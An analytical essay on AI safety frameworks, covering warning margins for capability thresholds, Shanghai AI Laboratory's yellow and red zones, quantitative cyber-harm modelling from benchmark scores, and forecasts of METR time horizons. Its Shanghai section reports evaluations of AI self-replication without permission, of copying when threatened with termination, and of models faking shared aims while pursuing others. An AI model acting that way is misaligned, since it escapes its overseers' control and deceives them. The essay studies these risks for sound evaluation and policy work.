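The draft's cyber tier begins when a model succeeds half the time on offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing a model that reaches this tier, the developer must be able to protect it against theft by most malicious attackers. Before releasing the model, the developer must check the identity of customers who want its advanced cyber abilities. Because the theft protections have to come before development, a test of the finished model would be too late. METR's imaginary developer therefore runs lighter tests during training, including one at each doubling of effective compute. It also repeats the full assessment of its most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions.

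Evaluators have to set the alert for this tier by dividing the eight-hour threshold rather than subtracting from it, because the length of task that models can manage tends to grow exponentially. Suppose this length doubles every four months, and better elicitation would increase it by half. Over six months it grows by a factor of about 2.8, so the alert belongs at 8 ÷ (2.8 × 1.5), or about 1.9 hours. If the doubling time falls to two months, the length grows eightfold over the same period and the alert drops to 40 minutes. Subtracting an hour and setting the alert at seven would leave almost no margin.

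METR's draft bases the size of its margins on how uncertain the results are. In another sample policy, METR sets warning scores conservatively, because simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for dangerous abilities. The developer then forecasts how much training compute its models would need to exceed those scores. Outsiders could later check such a forecast, but not a promise to leave an adequate margin.

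### The Shanghai zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has published results from a scheme that calls its thresholds yellow and red lines. The idea comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that AI safety should improve at the same rate as AI capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, this would be a 45-degree line. The red lines lie in the lower right, where capability far exceeds safety, and the yellow line comes before them. The diagram therefore covers both capability and safety, whereas Google DeepMind's critical levels describe what a model could do without safeguards.

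The laboratory used the lines to rate real models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Its researchers analyse each danger by deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that enables it. From this analysis, they set red lines at unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines at concrete threat scenarios that could lead to them. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine use with monitoring. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, its development or deployment should be suspended.

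In cyber offence, a hypothetical red line might be a long regional blackout. The environment would be a grid operator's network, the source would be a criminal group, and the capability would be the ability to find and exploit a weakness without expert help. The yellow line would be a scenario in which the group uses a model to break into such a network. The laboratory tested for this kind of ability by having models break into servers to find a hidden piece of text and, in a separate test, go from analysing a vulnerability to producing a working exploit on their own.

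Self-replication differs because the threat comes from the model itself. A hypothetical red line might be copies of a model running on machines that nobody can find or switch off. The yellow line would be a scenario in which an agent with access to a computing cluster starts a copy without permission. The laboratory tested whether an agent could set up a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision.

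In these examples, the gap between yellow and red is not a margin as the earlier formula defines it, because a threat scenario and an outcome have no common unit. Google DeepMind's alert and critical levels both describe ability, so an evaluator could in principle subtract one from the other. The environment and the source are also not properties of the model, so the same model might belong in the green zone inside a locked-down company network and in the yellow zone on the open internet.

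The researchers evaluated 18 models from seven developers, with a cut-off of 10 July 2025. No model crossed a red line.

| Danger | Zone in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
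| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion between agents | No zone given |

The green rating for AI research does not show that models are below OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds, which concern the ability to automate much of AI research. The experiment behind the rating tested whether models pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. That is a serious danger, but a model could pass the test and still have that ability. The ratings also do not show how OpenAI's strongest models would have been rated, because the only OpenAI models tested were GPT-4o and o4-mini, which is a small model built for speed.

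The entry for biology and chemistry differs from the others because it reports only that the researchers could not rule out a crossing. They wanted more detailed threat modelling before making a stronger claim. A developer that has to act in the meantime must choose a default, and a margin is useful only if that default is caution. Google's latest model raises the same issue. Google DeepMind's safety report on it, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), assesses the model against critical and tracked levels separately. The blogger Zvi, in a piece also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, observes that, according to the summary, various thresholds cannot be ruled out.

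In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the Shanghai study to version 1.5 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They tested 13 newer models, none from the first study, and revised the work on five dangers, leaving out collusion and the biological and chemical dangers. They added 17 cyber scenarios that were more complex, for a total of 32, and a test of whether models copy themselves when threatened with termination. They also tested remedies, including a training method that reduced by up to 62% how far persuasion shifted models' opinions.

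However, the new summary table has no column for zones. The 2025 table rated every danger except collusion, while the new one only describes the tests and marks what has changed. The abstract and introduction don't rate the new models as green or yellow either. Liu and colleagues report that recent reasoning models are much better at persuasion than earlier ones, but this doesn't show whether they have moved closer to the red line. Dropping the ratings may be reasonable if the tests have changed too much for the old zones to apply. But a warning line is most useful when evaluators apply it to successive generations of models, and a new line with a published explanation would have kept some of that value.

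The new cyber results also show how quickly a rating can become outdated. In the evaluation period, which ended in January 2026, models solved easy and medium tasks in the hidden-text challenges but consistently failed those that needed long-range planning or complex reverse engineering. OpenAI has since judged its Astra model to meet the Critical level for cybersecurity, so a developer that relied on the January results for a year would have had far too small a margin.

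### False alarms and missed crossings

A wider margin catches more dangerous models, but it also raises more false alarms. Suppose one model in twenty is near a red line, and the alarm goes off for 95% of those models but also for 30% of the others. Only about one alarm in seven will be real. After several false alarms, people may pay less attention to the next one, and a developer may look for reasons to raise the threshold.

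After a false alarm, the developer does extra testing, delays sales and assigns staff to safeguards that the model didn't need. If it also blocks answers about viruses or software weaknesses, customers such as vaccine researchers and network defenders lose a useful tool. When evaluators fail to notice that a model has crossed a red line, most of the harm falls on the victims of an attack or accident, many of whom will never have used the model. The developer may face lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but its losses could be only a small part of the total harm.

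This difference affects how probable danger must be before each party would want an alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed crossing. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and staying silent has an expected cost of *pM*. So the alarm is worth raising when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If *F* is $50 million and *M* is $5 billion, both invented figures, society should want an alarm whenever the probability exceeds about 1%. But if the developer would bear only 2% of the damage, or $100 million, it would minimise its own expected cost by waiting until the probability reaches 33%.

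Real developers care about more than their own finances, and many of their staff worry about these harms. Still, the calculation is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the margin, or at least to see it. Competition makes the problem worse. Google DeepMind argues that its recommended security levels will have limited social value unless the whole industry adopts them. When it judges whether a release is acceptable, it also considers whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards. Each of these judgements may be correct, since one more release adds little risk if the same help is already available. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that companies measuring their risks against their competitors' could weaken their standards together.

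The best way to make a wide margin practical is to reduce the cost of false alarms, because a developer that halts all work at every alert will be under pressure to set its threshold high. If an alert leads only to two more weeks of testing, *F* might be $1 million instead of $50 million, and raising the alarm becomes worthwhile at a probability of about 0.02%. Expensive steps, such as delaying a release, can wait for the results of the closer tests. But waiting is safe only if the developer keeps the model in-house, or under tight control, during that testing.

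This is harder with open models, whose files anyone can download. Thirteen of the 18 models in the 2025 Shanghai study were open. Nobody can impose controlled deployment on downloaded copies or withdraw them after a later test, and users can keep improving their prompts, tools and fine-tuning for years. For an open model, *e* therefore has to cover both what evaluators missed before release and every improvement that users may find afterward.

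## Converting test scores into estimates of harm

The calculation of when to raise an alarm used invented figures for the probability that a model is dangerous and for the damage from a missed crossing. Quantitative risk modelling tries to estimate such figures from test results. The approach comes from older industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, that split a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each one a probability and combined these into a probability for the whole accident. Researchers now do something similar for attacks that use AI, with far less data.

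### Actors, attempts, success and damage

Most of this work concerns cyberattacks, where researchers can measure harm in money and have at least some records of past attacks. For one type of attack, the expected harm in a year is

*H* = *n* × *k* × *q* × *D*

where *n* is the number of actors who try it, *k* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, *q* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the average damage from a success. The baseline is the value of *H* when attackers get no useful help from AI. Modellers then estimate each factor again for attackers who have a model with a particular benchmark score. The difference between the two values of *H* is the harm that AI adds.

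Suppose criminal groups encrypt the files of small companies and demand a ransom. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | No AI | Model scores 40% | Model scores 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| Attempts per group | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected annual harm | $100 million | $264 million | $648 million |

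The weaker model raises no factor by more than 60%, but the increases multiply. Expected harm rises to 2.64 times the baseline, an increase of $164 million a year. The stronger model scores twice as high and adds $548 million a year, more than three times as much.

An attack has several steps, so its chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each step. The 5% might come from a 25% chance of getting into the network, a 40% chance of spreading through it, and a 50% chance of encrypting the files. If the weaker model raises only the first chance, from 25% to 40%, the chance of success rises to 8%. Help with steps that attackers nearly always complete matters much less, since improving a step that already succeeds 85% of the time can raise *H* by at most 18%.

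The harm also depends on who can use the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, less than 1 if the developer restricts access, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the model. If vetting customers cut the factor from 1 to 0.2, the extra $164 million in the example would fall to about $33 million.

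Nobody knows any of these factors exactly, so modellers give each one a range and run the calculation many times, drawing a random value for each factor every time. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution instead of a single figure. In the example with the weaker model, suppose modellers are sure of everything except the damage. They think there is a 90% chance that the average success causes $0.5 million in damage and a 10% chance that it causes $6.5 million, perhaps because some victims supply hospitals. The average damage per success is still $1.1 million, so the expected harm is still $264 million. But the annual harm would be either $120 million or $1.56 billion, and the unlikely case accounts for more than half of the expected figure.

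### What experts made of a puzzle score

To fill in such a table, somebody has to decide, for example, that a score of 40% means an 8% chance of success, but no records connect the two. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the French non-profit SaferAI, asked experts to estimate this relationship. Their pilot study covered one step of an attack on a large American company, in which a criminal group has already got in through targeted phishing and needs malware that works there. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

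The researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from human hacking competitions, as their scale of AI ability. Each puzzle has a first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took. Models rarely solve a puzzle with a long first solve time if they fail those with short ones, so the times give a rough order of difficulty. The researchers picked five puzzles related to malware. The easiest, analysing a malicious script, took the fastest team 7 minutes, and the hardest, getting past a firewall, took five and a half hours.

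For each puzzle, the experts imagined a model that could solve that puzzle but no harder one, and estimated the criminals' chance of success with its help. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer, five minutes to discuss one another's answers and two and a half to revise their own. The researchers averaged the final estimates and did not ask the experts to agree.

The researchers invited 20 specialists in AI and cybersecurity from government, universities, research labs and think tanks. Seven answered every question, and the researchers removed answers from two who had misunderstood what was asked. To get estimates for first solve times between those of the five puzzles, they fitted a curve using Bayesian methods, which gave less weight to points where the experts disagreed more.

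From this curve, Murray and colleagues estimated that models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. If nothing else changed, that rise would multiply the expected harm by 1.2 to 1.4. They estimated a 40% to 65% chance of success with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The lower figures are now out of date, because later in 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already solve more than half of Cybench.

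The experts had worked in two separate groups. On the fourth puzzle, which had taken people about four hours, discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but moved the groups further apart. The first group's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before the discussion, and its three remaining experts finished at 55%, 60% and 60%. The two experts in the second group started at 32% and 35% and both finished at 33%. The final average was 48%, which was not close to anyone's estimate, and it might have been different if the researchers had divided the experts differently.

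The first group thought that a model able to solve such hard puzzles would help many criminal gangs a lot, because their technical skills are limited. The second group thought that a model could be good at isolated puzzles and still add little, because real malware development involves many connected problems at once. The researchers acknowledge that more puzzles of the same kind would not settle this disagreement, and they would prefer uplift studies of something close to the real task.

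The experts also asked how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle once or every time. Different assumptions about any of these would produce different estimates. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

### Nine attacks and two kinds of estimator

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) extends the modeling from one step of an attack to nine whole attacks. It uses a method that a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes in full. The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They also include data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against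 small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

The researchers broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. They built the baselines on industry and government data, mostly from before criminals used AI widely, and had an expert review each one. These data are patchy, since attackers don't publish their failures and many victims don't report attacks.

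They then represented each attack as a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows that run from each quantity to the ones that depend on it. Arrows run from the benchmark scores to the number of actors, the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of completing each step. Further arrows run from all of these to the total harm. The chance of a successful attack is

*q* = P(*s*₁ | *B*) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *B*) × P(*s*₃ | *s*₂, *B*) × …

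where *s*ᵢ is success at step *i* and *B* is the benchmark score. Each step's chance depends on success at the step before because an attacker who is good enough to get into a network is probably also better than average at moving around in it. Treating the steps as independent would make the attack look less likely than it is, just as it did for M's three missing steps.

The team again used the Cybench benchmark and added BountyBench, which consists of 40 real software vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. They rejected most of the other cyber benchmarks they considered, often because those used multiple-choice questions or had a language model mark the answers. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering (tricking people), so estimates of how AI affects phishing are based on how well a model hacks software.

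Using a human panel for all nine scenarios would have required a lot of work from the experts. The ransomware scenario for small companies alone has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason, and then revise them after a discussion. Of the 43 experts the team approached, nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates in the role of five invented cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

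The human panel and the language model both made estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario, so the two can be compared there. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the panel's on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied. If three quantities were each 70% too low, their product would be about 1/37 of the correct value. The panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was much larger than the model's, in places by more than a factor of ten.

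The language model also sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder benchmark task, which was illogical because its instructions said that the imagined attacker's AI could do all the easier tasks as well. The human panel as a whole avoided this mistake, but individual experts' estimates had other problems. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline it was supposed to build on, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

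Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one might expect if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another, so some of the ranges are probably poor indicators of how wrong the estimate could be.

The team calculated the harm for the best AI available in October 2025 and for an imagined system that could do every task in both benchmarks. The best available AI increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest in amateur phishing, the scenario the benchmarks suited least. The imagined system increased the harm further. Which of the four factors contributed most varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per actor. Now that OpenAI places Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, the imagined system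 is probably a better guide than the 2025 AI.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the best available AI seemed to reduce the expected harm. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. This is possible, but Murray and colleagues found that part of the apparent reduction came from how the language model estimated harm. The baseline ranges had long tails of unlikely but very costly outcomes, and the language model often replaced these ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones. In the invented ransomware example, dropping the 10% chance of very costly attacks would cut the expected harm from $264 million to $120 million, even if the estimate for a typical attack stayed the same.

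The uncertainty was wide, and in nearly every scenario it grew as the AI became more capable. In the human panel's results for small-company ransomware, at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes were less harmful than the average. A few very bad outcomes account for much of the expected harm, and the researchers think experts find such outcomes particularly hard to estimate.

Some of the model's omissions inflate its estimates of harm, because it assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders do not improve their methods in response. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures at this stage, and suggest using the models to compare risks and set priorities.

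### Comparing the estimate with a risk threshold

Because a risk threshold includes a probability, expected harm alone cannot show whether a model exceeds it. Suppose the threshold is a 5% chance that ransomware against small companies costs more than $1 billion in a year. With the weaker model in the example, there is a 10% chance that the annual harm will be $1.56 billion, so the model is over the threshold even though the expected harm is only $264 million.

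The comparison also depends on the baseline. Anterola and colleagues start from a recent estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model increased this by 1%, it would add $5 billion a year, with a range of $1 billion to $10 billion. The losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled only $16.6 billion, and 1% of that is $166 million. If the limit were $1 billion a year, the same model would exceed it using the first baseline but fall far below it using the second. Anterola and colleagues prefer the larger baseline because most losses go unreported, but they treat it as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

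A limit of $1 billion has a basis in California and New York laws, which define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. However, the California figure applies to a single incident, while risk models usually produce annual totals. If an AI model led to 10,000 extra thefts a year of $200,000 each, it would add $2 billion in annual damage without causing any single incident near the legal limit.

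Expected harm provides a common unit for red lines that companies word differently. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level for cyber, which depends on ability, without reaching Google DeepMind's critical level, which depends on added harm. But the figures in their worked examples are illustrative guesses.

Estimates of harm don't establish how much risk is acceptable. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford and the OECD asked experts how to set limits on acceptable risk, but not what those limits should be. In late 2024, 166 of the 379 experts they invited rated some or all of 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

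| Statement about risk thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Companies may play down risks to stay below them | 1.44 |
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| They should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Expert opinion should be a basis for them | 0.63 |
| Limits in other industries should be a basis for them | 0.61 |
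| Cost-benefit analysis should be a basis for them | 0.59 |
| Exceeding one should automatically block deployment | 0.00 |
| The risks people accept in daily life should be a basis for them | −0.02 |

The experts wanted risk thresholds to influence decisions but were evenly balanced on whether thresholds should determine them. This makes sense if the estimates are as uncertain as the cyber studies suggest. The experts only moderately supported (0.62) making thresholds of any kind numerical, and about a third were neutral.

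A system with two limits, which some other industries use, had more support. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable, and below the lower one, no further safeguards are necessary. Between them, a company must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the ransomware example, suppose the limits on added harm are $10 million and $500 million a year. The weaker model adds $164 million, so its developer would have to consider vetting customers. If vetting cost $20 million a year and prevented $131 million of harm, the developer would have to do it. The benefit is so much larger than the cost that this would be true even if the estimate of harm were several times too high.

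Participants from companies were less supportive of deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, with an average of −0.08 compared with 0.70 for everyone else. Only about a fifth of those who gave their sector worked in companies, so this is weak evidence about the industry. But a company that accepted the idea would have to justify its capability thresholds in terms of harm, which few have done.

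It is still unclear what the wider public would accept. Schuett and colleagues also held an open consultation, but only 45 people volunteered, and at least three of them had also answered the expert survey. Thirteen participants discussed limits based on the probability and severity of harm. One objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

### The argument over numbers

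This objection is strongest for rare harms. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters on the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, one of which was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The question was about the risk in 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

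Taken at face value, the change would add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. But a decade without such an epidemic would do little to show which estimate was better, because that would happen 97% of the time if the annual risk were 0.3% and 86% of the time if it were 1.5%. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to biological weapons and decided that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical limit.

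Researchers can test some parts of such an estimate sooner. Forecasters predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial of mid-2025 models. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that people with strong forecasting records were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. Once participants had seen the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak were much closer together. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That last estimate is hard to check, but the trial showed that expertise in viruses doesn't make someone good at predicting how much AI helps people work with them, so panels of specialists should probably include trained forecasters.

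Small panels are a problem in cybersecurity too. Most of the experts invited declined, and with only five or nine on a panel, one unusual answer can change the average a great deal. A larger panel would reduce this kind of error, but it would not help if nearly everyone shared a mistaken belief about what hacking puzzles show.

People may also forget that a figure such as $264 million is an estimate and treat it as a measurement. A developer could also adjust a few inputs until the estimate for its model fell below the limit. Because the factors are multiplied together, small adjustments could be enough. If a developer reduced each of the four factors by 20%, the expected harm would fall by 59%, and each change might look reasonable on its own.

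The main reply is that a verbal judgement depends on the same guesses. Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives criminals "no meaningful uplift" and releases it. The developer has implicitly decided that the extra actors, attempts, successes and damage will together be small, but a critic cannot tell which of these it considered or how small it thought they were. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing the numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. In the pilot, for example, the two groups turned out to disagree about whether puzzles resemble real work, which researchers can investigate.

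I think this reply succeeds against anyone who wants to go back to words alone.

Whether an estimate of harm is precise enough to act on depends on where the limit lies relative to the estimate's range. If a model could plausibly add between $30 million and $2 billion of harm a year, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the model is below a limit of $1 billion, but precise enough to show that it is below a limit of $50 billion. When the range includes the limit, modellers can work out which factor contributes most to the range's width, and evaluators can test that factor next.

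Developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice have to model and estimate systemic risks. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes, doesn't define them, and experts haven't agreed on what they are. The paper recommends combining risk models with independent evaluation and having institutions keep the models up to date. For example, an outside body could choose the baseline and the experts before the developer runs its tests, so that nobody could pick them to suit the score.

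## Estimating how fast the distance shrinks

An estimate of harm applies to a model with a particular score, and scores keep rising. Developers therefore need to know when their models will reach a red line, not just whether their current models have. The forecasts for M assumed linear progress, but several measures of AI ability have grown exponentially. The best known is METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

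### How METR fits the curve

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. When METR has no reliable human times for a task, it relies mostly on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR introduced in January 2026 lack reliable human times.

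A model then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. If *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the length, the curve is

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

A higher *α* means a more capable model, and a higher *β* means success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) equals 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the horizon is *h* = 2^(*α* ÷ *β*).

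The curve is easiest to read when *β* is about 0.69, because the odds of success are then simply *h* ÷ *t*. With that slope, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have these chances:

| Length of task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 96 to 1 | 99% |
| 4 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 167 hours | About 1 to 10 | 9% |

These figures are averages over tasks that differ widely. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

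### From a horizon to a date

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the time until they reach a target is

*T* = *D* × log₂(target ÷ present)

where *D* is the doubling time and the logarithm counts the doublings that remain. Take a present horizon of 16 hours, the highest value that METR considers reliable with its January tasks, and an invented target of 167 hours, which is about one working month. The target is 10.4 times the present horizon, so about 3.4 doublings remain.

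| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | About 300 days |
| Four months | 8-fold | About 410 days |
| 207 days | 3.4-fold | About 700 days |

METR estimated the 89-day figure from models released since 2024 and published it with its January 2026 announcement of Time Horizon 1.1. The figure may be slightly off because METR corrected a modelling mistake in March. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for the same chart. The slowest rate is close to METR's original estimate of seven months, which the blog post *METR time horizons now 10x year* contrasts with the faster recent trend.

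The estimated date depends heavily on the doubling time and much less on the target. Raising the target from one working month to two adds only one doubling, which takes 89 days on the fastest trend. People who disagree by a factor of two about where a red line lies can therefore plan for fairly similar dates, but they still have to choose a trend.

Errors in the present horizon also shift the date. ErnestScribbler, a LessWrong user, repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a fixed target, that would shift the date by 1.2 doublings, or about 107 days on the fastest trend and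 146 days if horizons double every four months. The analysis could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower.

The formula also assumes that each doubling is an equally large step. Nguyen and Fithian checked this by allowing the relationship between a task's length and its difficulty for AI to curve. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Elsewhere the relationship is close to a straight line, so the assumption seems reasonable for long tasks, up to the longest in METR's suite.

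### When the doubling time changes

The UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity estimates show how quickly a trend can go out of date. The Institute first estimated that the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 8 months, and later shortened this to 4.7 months. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the newest models then exceeded both trends. METR's sample safety framework sets its cyber tier at eight-hour tasks. A developer whose model could complete two-hour tasks, two doublings short of the tier, would have had 16 months at the original rate but about nine at the revised one. A couple of unusually strong models don't prove that the rate has changed again, but if a developer waits for proof, its model might reach the tier first.

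AI may also be shortening the doubling time, because developers use their models to build the next ones. METR studied this at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If the faster pace cut the doubling time from four months to two, the 410 days in the table would become about 205. METR thinks progress could have sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3, which would give between 140 and 320 days.

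Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also warns that the index it used covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look faster by comparison.

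Progress could also slow down. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes part of the faster trend to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It predicts that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing and developers can no longer increase it so quickly. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a major obstacle in the next twelve months, but says it isn't confident in that conclusion.

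In the example, the crossing dates predicted by the fastest and slowest trends are about 400 days apart. If a developer plans for a doubling time of 207 days and the actual doubling time is 89 days, its safeguards will be about 400 days late.

### Half the time, on tidy tasks

These dates all use a 50% success rate, which may be the wrong rate for a red line. As with Irregular's cut-offs, the right rate depends on whether an attacker can tolerate failure. In the table of chances, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes 9% of month-long tasks. That may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, so a model might be dangerous long before its 50% horizon reaches a month. But GPT-5 failed many tasks on every attempt, which suggests that retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent.

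An attacker who gets only one attempt needs much greater reliability. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* draws a similar contrast in business, where a 50% success rate is very useful if a person checks the output and discards the failures, but disastrous if the output goes straight to a customer, because the standard there is between 95% and 99.9%. With the slope used above, the 80% horizon reaches any given length two doublings after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon reaches it about 6.6 doublings after. If horizons double every four months, the delay is eight months for 80% reliability and about 26 months for 99%.

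METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be sensitive to mistakes in the tasks. In a set of 100 tasks, a 99% reliable model would be expected to fail only one, so a single task with a faulty scoring program could account for all the expected failures.

METR's tasks are also mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field where horizons are a thousand times shorter is ten doublings behind, which is more than three years if each doubling takes four months. A software horizon is therefore poor evidence about when a model will be able to guide a novice through laboratory work.

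Even within software, real work is messier than the tests. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own research. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extending METR's trend gives estimates 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google one.

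A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real-work horizons grow as fast as benchmark horizons, they will reach any given length about 20 months later, so the gap only delays the crossing. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

Progress looks different if we tolerate higher failure rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. AI may be getting better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The gains on long tasks are more worrying for a red line that a lucky attacker could cross, while Naam's figure is more relevant to one that requires an AI system to work unsupervised for months.

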